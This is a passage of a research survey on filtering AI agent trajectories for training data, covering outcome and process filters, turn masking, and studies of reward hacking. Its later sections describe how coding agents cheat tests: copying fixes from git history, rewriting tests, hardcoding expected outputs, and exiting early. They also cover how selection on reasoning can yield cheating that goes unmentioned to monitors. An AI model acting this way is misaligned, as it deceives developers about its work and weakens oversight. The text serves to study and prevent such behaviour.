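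An example run they publish, on a GAIA question, shows how small such a fault can be. The agent had to work out how many cups of honey to remove from a gallon before the remaining honey weighs less than a gallon of mayonnaise, using densities from a particular set of LibreTexts chemistry materials. It opened a page on a different site, thought that the page "appears to be" from the right source, and then stated that it had found the densities in the specified materials. Its arithmetic is right and gives six cups, and an outcome filter would check only that number.

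The altered `page_count` run might pass the check on claims, because the agent says it will run a test and then submits without claiming that the test ran. One of Peng and colleagues' criteria may suit this case better, because it removed runs in which the agent assumed it had succeeded without verifying it.

Yang, Le and colleagues (2025), in *ToolMind Technical Report*, checked runs against the user's intent. They first wrote a goal for a simulated user, such as finding out whether a warehouse has a product in stock. One model then played the user, another the assistant and a third the tools. A judge kept a conversation only if it was coherent and covered the user's goal. An assistant could pass this check while doing something other than what it had just announced, as long as the user got what they wanted. A second judge reviewed individual turns for logic, coherence and correct tool use,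 and might have caught some of those cases.

### Failed steps

Developers disagree about how many errors a good run may contain. Tang and colleagues excluded data with failed tool calls. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues discarded a run if a tool returned an error or an empty result, even though they attribute most such failures to the network or server rather than the agent.

*VeriGraph* (2026), on agents that analyse data, describes a much looser rule that drops a run as unreliable only if more than half of its code cells fail. The method then splits the remaining runs into single steps and discards the steps whose own code fails. Earlier mistakes stay in the history when the next step corrects or avoids them, as they do with loss masking.

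The looser rule seems better for most agents, because it keeps examples of recovery. In command-line work, the strict rule would also discard most successful runs, judging by Zhao and colleagues' audit.

### Keeping failed runs for their process

*Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence*, from October 2026, rejects final success as the criterion for keeping a run. DeepSeek-V4-Pro attempted each of 1,535 terminal tasks twice. GPT-5.6 Luna then judged each run by three criteria, without a label showing whether the run had passed.

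- **Validity.** The log must be coherent enough to connect the agent's decisions with their results. A badly formatted command is acceptable if the agent notices it and recovers.
- **Progress based on evidence.** The agent must use file contents, error messages and test results to guide its work. Ruling out an approach or finding the cause of a problem counts as progress, even if the task remains unsolved.
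- **Training value.** The run must show connected work over many turns, such as gathering evidence, building something and checking it. Waiting, repeated polling and mechanical loops earn no credit.

The researchers kept 2,852 of the 3,070 runs, or 93%. The teacher's pass rate was 50% on a sample of 100 tasks. If that rate held for all the tasks, about 1,535 runs passed, so at least 1,300 of the runs the researchers kept were failures that an outcome filter would have discarded.

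The filter also probably left a lot of repetition in the data. In the sample, 13.2% of the teacher's actions were exact repeats, and removing 7% of the runs is unlikely to have changed that share much.

Training on these runs raised Qwen3.5-27B from 41.6% to 55.8% on Terminal-Bench 2.0. The student from *Terminal-Universe*, which started from the same model, scored 52.8% after training on more than ten times as many runs. A training set with many failed runs can therefore work very well, but this comparison doesn't show that keeping them helped, because the tasks and the teacher were different too. The researchers' ablations vary the teacher, student size and amount of data, but not the filter.

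### Masking single turns

The AllSpark Team masked faulty turns in the runs that passed its first filter. It had a model criticise a sample of runs freely, then turned the recurring criticisms into a rubric. For each turn, the judge gets the question, the correct answer and a fixed number of neighbouring turns, and decides whether to keep or mask the turn.

The team let the judge mask at most 10% of the turns in any run, because a turn that looks wasteful by itself is often reasonable exploration. This limits the damage from an overly harsh judge, the main risk in the WebSTAR experiments, but it also limits the benefit in bad runs. The version of the `page_count` run with two redundant calls has nine steps, so a strict 10% limit would not let the judge mask either call. In a search run of fifty turns, the judge could mask five. The judge also reads only nearby turns, so it can't tell when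 a search repeats one from thirty turns earlier.

In *SWE-MeM*, Gao, Zeng and colleagues (2026) kept only coding runs that passed their tests, then used rules to mask faulty messages, such as empty, repeated or cut-off messages and invalid tool calls. Most of their other rules concern a tool that lets the agent replace part of its history with a summary. They masked a summary if it removed more than 80% of the tokens it replaced, which may lose important details, or less than 20%, which saves too little space. For example, if the agent summarised 10,000 tokens, the student would train on a summary of 4,000 tokens but not on one of 1,500 or 9,000.

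In a second stage of training, the developers added a check for redundant calls. For part of the data, a judge kept only runs in which the agent did not look up information already in its own summary. This kind of redundancy is easier to judge than redundancy in general, because the summary is a short list of what the agent should already know.

### How many runs the filters keep

Few of the recipes give the number of runs both before and after filtering. Three that do kept very different shares.

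| Source | Filter | Before | After | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou, Li and colleagues | model judge of process and evidence | 3,534 | 2,301 | 65% |
| *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* | model judge of process | 3,070 | 2,852 | 93% |
| *ZGCM-1* | tests only | 22,309 | 15,748 | 71% |

The *ZGCM-1* figures come from terminal runs that its developers set aside for an experiment, not from the main training set. The first row assumes one run per task.

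Yang, Le and colleagues filtered some public data more strictly. From 112,960 conversations in one collection, they ended up with 20,017 training examples. They split each conversation into one example per assistant message, so at most 18% of the conversations contributed any examples.

A low share doesn't necessarily mean a better filter, because the share also depends on how good the runs were before filtering. *ZGCM-1*'s developers also trained on 30,000 software runs in which agents executed no code. Tests can't filter such runs by outcome, so any filter has to rely on the process or the text of the patch.

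### Comparisons that isolate a filter

*ZGCM-1* reports that removing about half of the candidate training examples raised the average score on six benchmarks from 67.78 to 68.83. Its developers conclude that quality matters more than quantity. But one reasoning benchmark, BBH, rose by 10.10 points, which accounts for more than the whole gain, so the other five must have fallen by about 0.8 points on average. The experiment is also weak evidence about agents, since agent runs make up only 3.5% of the final training examples.

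In a more relevant test, Yang, Le and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on their simulated conversations with and without the filter on individual turns. They then tested the resulting models on customer-service requests in τ-bench and its successor τ²-bench, and on BFCL-v4, a broad test of tool use.

| Benchmark | Without turn filter | With turn filter |
|---|---|---|
| τ-bench, retail | 42.6 | 42.6 |
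| τ-bench, airline | 28.0 | 42.0 |
| τ²-bench, retail | 47.4 | 43.0 |
| τ²-bench, airline | 48.0 | 42.0 |
| τ²-bench, telecom | 29.8 | 31.6 |
| BFCL-v4, overall | 44.1 | 46.9 |

The customer-service results don't support their conclusion that the filter significantly improves performance. The 14-point gain on τ-bench's airline tasks is 7 tasks out of 50, or about 1.5 standard errors, and the student did worse with the filter on τ²-bench's airline tasks. Across all 443 customer-service tasks, the percentages convert to 175 solved without the filter and 176 with it.

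The gain of 2.8 points on BFCL-v4 is better evidence, because that benchmark is much larger. The filter also removed training examples, so a comparison using training sets of equal size might have shown a somewhat larger gain. The judge gave each turn a single yes or no for coherence, logic and tool use together, so the experiment can't show which kind of fault was worth removing.

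## Passing by cheating, and what filters leave in the trained model

Loops, redundant calls and intent mismatches make a run worse, but the agent still solves the task. An agent can also pass the tests by cheating. It may find the developers' fix in the repository's history and copy it, rewrite the tests, or write code that returns the expected output for each test input. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), a study of models trained to cheat, includes a cruder method in which the program exits before any test runs.

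In the `page_count` example, the agent could leave the faulty division alone and add a line that returns 4 whenever the inputs are 10 and 3. Tests that the agent never saw would catch this, because `page_count(11, 3)` would still return 3 instead of 4. But if the agent ran `git log`, found a later commit with the fix and copied the changed line, its patch would be correct and would pass any fair test.

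### Why an outcome filter favours cheats

An outcome filter makes loops rarer because looping runs fail more often, but it makes cheating more common because runs that cheat pass more often. Suppose a teacher copies the fix from the history in 100 of 1,000 runs and passes 95 of those, but passes only 270 of the other 900. Runs that cheat are 10% of the total before the filter and 26% after it.

Many process checks would make this worse. An agent that has found the answer has no reason to loop, reread files or search widely, so its run tends to be short and tidy. Keeping the shortest passing run for each task worked fairly well in the P2T experiments, but with an open history that rule would favour runs that copied the fix.

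### Closing the repository history

Tao and colleagues noticed that their teacher model, Qwen3-Coder-480B, sometimes looked up fixes in the Git history. For real issues, they deleted every commit and log message dated after the issue. For synthetic tasks, they deleted the whole history, because they had made these tasks by breaking working code and the correct version was in an earlier commit.

On 100 sampled tasks, closing the history lowered the teacher's pass rate from 31% to 30% and lengthened its average run from 61.8 to 62.5 turns. Either this teacher rarely gained from cheating, or the sample was too small to show the gain.

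They also dropped about 500 low-quality passing runs, including some in which the agent had modified the tests. The student's resolve rate on SWE-bench Verified rose from 40.4% to 41.0%, a gain of three tasks, which is well within the noise. Resolve rate is also a poor measure of this filter because it doesn't count how often the student tries to change a test.

*SWE-Master* blocks `git log` and `git show` instead, both when collecting runs and during reinforcement learning. An agent that tries either one gets a message that the command isn't allowed. This is easier to set up than rewriting thousands of repositories, but other Git commands can show the same commits. The block also prevents an agent from reading old history for legitimate reasons, such as learning why a line exists. The blocked attempt stays in the log, so the student trains on it unless a developer masks that step.

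SWE-Prime's Git score, described earlier, detects leaks after a run has ended and doesn't penalize harmless uses of the Git history. However, Zheng and colleagues average that score with four others, so copying the answer lowers a run's score no more than making the same tool call twice in a row. An otherwise perfect run that copied the fix would score 0.80, above the 0.76 of the looping `page_count` run. It would be better to reject any run with a leak. Zheng and colleagues don't report how many runs had leaks.

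The judge in *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* rejects any run that relies on leaked answers, tampers with the environment's internal state or bypasses the interfaces the agent is supposed to use. The RSI-Dojo researchers also removed runs in which they detected cheating.

Two of these projects tested their trained students with the history both closed and open. The table gives resolve rates on SWE-bench Verified.

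| Student | History closed | History open |
|---|---|---|
| Tao and colleagues, 8B | 42.2% | 44.4% |
| Tao and colleagues, 32B | 52.6% | 57.6% |
| *SWE-Master*, fine-tuned | 57.8% | 57.0% |
| *SWE-Master*, after reinforcement learning | 61.4% | 58.4% |

Tao and colleagues' larger student model solved 25 more tasks when the repository history was open, although its training runs came from repositories with the later fixes removed. The gap is about 1.6 standard errors, so it could be chance. If the gap is real, the student looked up answers in the history, which it could not have learned to do from those runs.

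The *SWE-Master* students did slightly worse with Git available. The fine-tuned student tried to look up the fix on 51 tasks and solved 57% of them. This matches its overall rate, so the attempts apparently didn't help. The researchers suggest that it was bad at cheating because it had never seen cheating succeed. That is plausible, but it still tried on about one task in ten. Keeping successful cheats out of the training data doesn't remove a habit the student already has or one it learns from blocked attempts.

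### What a few cheats can do

Cheating is hard to measure exactly in repository tasks. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) used a simpler task in which a model must combine a few given numbers to reach a target. The model writes its answer in one file and can also edit a second file, which contains the test. A run counts as cheating if the test passes but the arithmetic is wrong, and a short program can check this without error.

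The teacher, o4-mini, wrote about 16,000 solutions. It occasionally cheated when it couldn't find a correct answer, for example by making the test always return true. An ordinary outcome filter kept the 15,599 solutions that passed. About 1.2% of these, or fewer than 200, were cheats.

Students fine-tuned on this set almost never cheated at first. The researchers then trained them with reinforcement learning that rewarded any answer that passed the editable test. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B learned to cheat on 80% to 90% of problems. Neither model learned to cheat from the same reinforcement learning without the fine-tuning.

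Khalifa and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on data with and without the cheats, then gave both models identical reinforcement learning. With the cheats removed, cheating stayed near zero and the model solved about 78% of the problems honestly, more than under any other remedy they tried. The two training sets differed in size by only about 1%, so the amount of data can't explain this result. Testing the models right after fine-tuning, before reinforcement learning, would have shown almost no difference between them.

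The share of cheats in the training data seems to matter more than the number. Llama-3.2-3B cheated less than 20% of the time after training on the full set, which contained nearly 200 cheats. It cheated about 80% of the time after training on 2,000 examples that included only 100 cheats (5%).

The habit also carried over to new tasks. On HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct cheated in 38% of the solutions that passed the visible tests, up from 3%. The model hardcoded expected outputs on HumanEval, whereas in the number game it had overridden the test. GPT-5-nano, a small model, identified the cheats, and its agreement with human readers was moderate to good (κ between 0.60 and 0.81).

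These results depend on the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, which used the same loophole as the fine-tuning data. A developer who keeps the tests out of the model's reach might see no effect. Models also varied a lot. Llama-3.1-8B never learned to cheat, while two of the eight models learned it from reinforcement learning alone. Each task took a single response, so the experiment doesn't show how a student learns from a cheat in the middle of a sixty-step run.

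### Training mostly on cheats

Other researchers have deliberately fine-tuned models on cheating to see how far it spreads. In *School of Reward Hacks* (2025), Taylor, Chua and colleagues found that training on a dataset of mostly hand-picked cheats on harmless tasks led to misaligned behaviour elsewhere. *Supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises* describes a larger set of 8,993 tasks, in which the model is told how its answer will be scored. When people checked the tasks, 88% of those that allowed cheating worked as intended. Training on cheats that did minor harm greatly increased successful cheating on tasks where the harm was serious.

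Training on cheating does not always lead to broader misalignment. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that GPT-4o, fine-tuned on examples of cheating, gave no misaligned answers on the main test, the same as a version trained on honest examples. However, the paper also reports more activity in an internal feature it associates with a toxic persona, and treats this increase as a possible early warning.

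None of these experiments used training data like a normal filtered set, in which cheats are a small minority. They show what a student can learn from cheats, while *Countdown-Code* gives a better idea of what it learns from a few that the filter misses.

### Honest answers from a teacher told to cheat

Removing every cheat may still not be enough. In *Training a reward hacker despite perfect labels*, Azarbal and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o-mini coding problems with visible tests, one of which was wrong. The model could pass them all only by treating one input as a special case. An extra instruction told it to do this if necessary, and it cheated in 28% of its answers.

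The researchers sampled ten answers per problem, selected honest ones, and removed any remaining cheating answers with a model judge and by hand, which left 146 examples. They then deleted the instruction to cheat from these examples and fine-tuned the same model on them. On new problems of the same kind, the model cheated significantly more than before training. When they left the instruction in place during training, it cheated less.

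The likely explanation is the reasoning before each answer. Half of the examples mentioned the tests, 32% stated an intention to pass them, and 20% noted that a test was wrong. In one example, the model had to write a function that returns the smallest of three numbers. It noticed that the test expected 20 for the inputs 10, 20 and 0, considered working around it, and then wrote the correct function. The student therefore trained on the model's unprompted thinking about a dishonest answer as well as on its honest one.

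Azarbal and colleagues trained other models on the same examples. GPT-4o cheated more afterwards, while GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which already cheated often, cheated less. In every case, deleting the instruction led to more cheating than keeping it. This suggests that a model doesn't need to share the teacher's weights to be affected.

Readers of the post objected that the judge might have missed some cheats. Azarbal replied that the researchers had searched manually and removed the two or three they found. Readers also objected that honest answers might come mainly from problems where cheating is awkward, but taking ten samples per problem reduces that bias. The most important gap is that the researchers didn't train a student on the answers alone. If the increase disappeared without the reasoning, that would confirm the explanation.

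The result also depends on an unusual setup, in which the teacher was instructed to cheat and the student never saw that instruction. The researchers say this is almost certainly not why leading models cheat today. However, deleting instructions is fairly common in agent training, and Cheng and colleagues did it with the guidelines they gave their teacher. With good guidelines, the same mechanism should help, because the student learns to act as if it had them. Azarbal and others later used this principle in a method that generates answers under instructions that discourage misbehaviour, then trains on those answers under more permissive instructions.

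### Traits that leave no visible trace

In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud and colleagues found a case in which even reading every example would not help. In one experiment, they told a teacher model to be obsessed with cats and had it continue sequences of numbers. The sequences didn't mention cats, but a student model trained on them sometimes took on the obsession. According to *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models and also showed it in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Other researchers found it in Gemma-3-4B.

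The usual condition is that the teacher and student start from the same base model, which is why Azarbal and colleagues tested their examples on different models. The title of the 2026 paper proposes that the effect also depends on fine-tuning with LoRA. This is hard to check for the OpenAI models because the company doesn't publish how its fine-tuning service works.

Training a small open model on runs from a much larger one doesn't meet the first condition, so the risk is probably low. The risk is higher in rejection-sampling fine-tuning, where a model often serves as its own teacher. Even then, the student can only pick up a new trait if something gave it to the teacher, such as an instruction that the developer later deleted.

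### What an intent check can catch

The table applies two versions of an intent check to four possible steps in the `page_count` run. The first compares only the type of action, as the TQS word list does, and the second uses a careful reader.

| Thought | Action | Same type of action? | Same meaning? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Run the tests." | submit | no | no |
| "Edit the division so it rounds up." | return 4 for the inputs 10 and 3 | yes | no |
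| "Edit the function to return 4 for the reported case." | return 4 for the inputs 10 and 3 | yes | yes |
| "I could return 4 for that case, but I'll edit the division." | round the division up | yes | yes |

A careful reader would catch the concealed cheat in the second row. Neither version catches the bad plan in the third row, which the agent states and then follows. A run full of such steps would get a perfect score for consistency. The ablation in which Li and colleagues removed their consistency score therefore doesn't show whether consistent runs contain good plans.

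The fourth row resembles the examples that made GPT-4o-mini cheat more. The action is honest and matches the thought, so an intent check would not reject it. To find this kind of step, a judge would need to be asked separately whether the agent considered passing without solving the task.

A developer can also test for cheating without relying on the agent's reasoning. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) counts a response as a cheat if it succeeds only while the loophole exists. For a coding agent, applying this test could mean restoring the original test files and running the patch on new inputs. These checks would expose altered tests and hardcoded outputs, but not a copied fix, because the copied patch works. To catch a copied fix, the developer would have to inspect the log or have the agent attempt the task again without access to the repository history.

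### Selecting runs by their stated reasoning

If a judge rejects runs in which the agent plans to cheat, the remaining runs might teach a student to cheat without saying so. The student's reasoning would then be less useful for monitoring.

The evidence for this worry comes from reinforcement learning. Khalifa and colleagues cite work by Baker and colleagues (2025) in which a model under strong optimization pressure kept cheating at a high rate but hid its intention. When training penalizes a model for revealing a plan to cheat, the model can avoid the penalty by not cheating or by hiding the plan, and reinforcement learning gives it many attempts to discover that hiding works.

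Fine-tuning on filtered runs is different, because the student can't try out ways of satisfying the judge. The filter selects once from existing runs, but it can still skew the selection. Suppose that 100 passing runs contain cheats, and that the agent states its plan to cheat in 70 of them. A judge that reads only the reasoning might remove 63 of those 70. The number of cheats would fall from 100 to 37, but the share in which the agent never mentions the cheat would rise from 30% to 81%. These numbers are hypothetical, and the drop in cheats could matter more than the rise in the share that go unmentioned.

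One approach is to check actions before reasoning. A rule that detects leaked patches and altered tests removes cheating trajectories as readily when their reasoning hides the cheating as when it admits it. If the rule works well, few cheating trajectories remain for a later check on reasoning to skew toward hidden cheating.

Leaving the reasoning alone also has a drawback, since thoughts about cheating may have caused the rise in cheating in the experiment with honest answers. Azarbal suggested repeating the experiment with answers whose reasoning doesn't mention the tests, and predicted that if this halved mentions of the tests, the effect would shrink by 40% for GPT-4o-mini and by 70% for the other models.

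The kind of check also matters. Some developers, such as Tang and colleagues, reject runs in which the reasoning contradicts the output. This favours reasoning that lets a reader see what the agent is doing, so if it affects the student at all, it should make the student easier to monitor. Rejecting runs because the plan *sounds* bad is riskier, because it favours plans that sound harmless. The risk probably also grows when a model trains on its own selected runs for many rounds, as in *STaR*, because each round selects from the output of a model already trained on earlier selections. With enough rounds, this starts to resemble reinforcement learning.

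A researcher could measure the effect in fine-tuning with a fairly simple experiment. They would train one student on runs selected by actions alone and another on an equal number selected by both actions and reasoning. Both students would then attempt problems like those in *Shallow Beliefs*, where the tests are deliberately wrong and an honest solution can't pass. The researcher would count how often each student cheats, and in what share of those cases its reasoning includes an admission of cheating.
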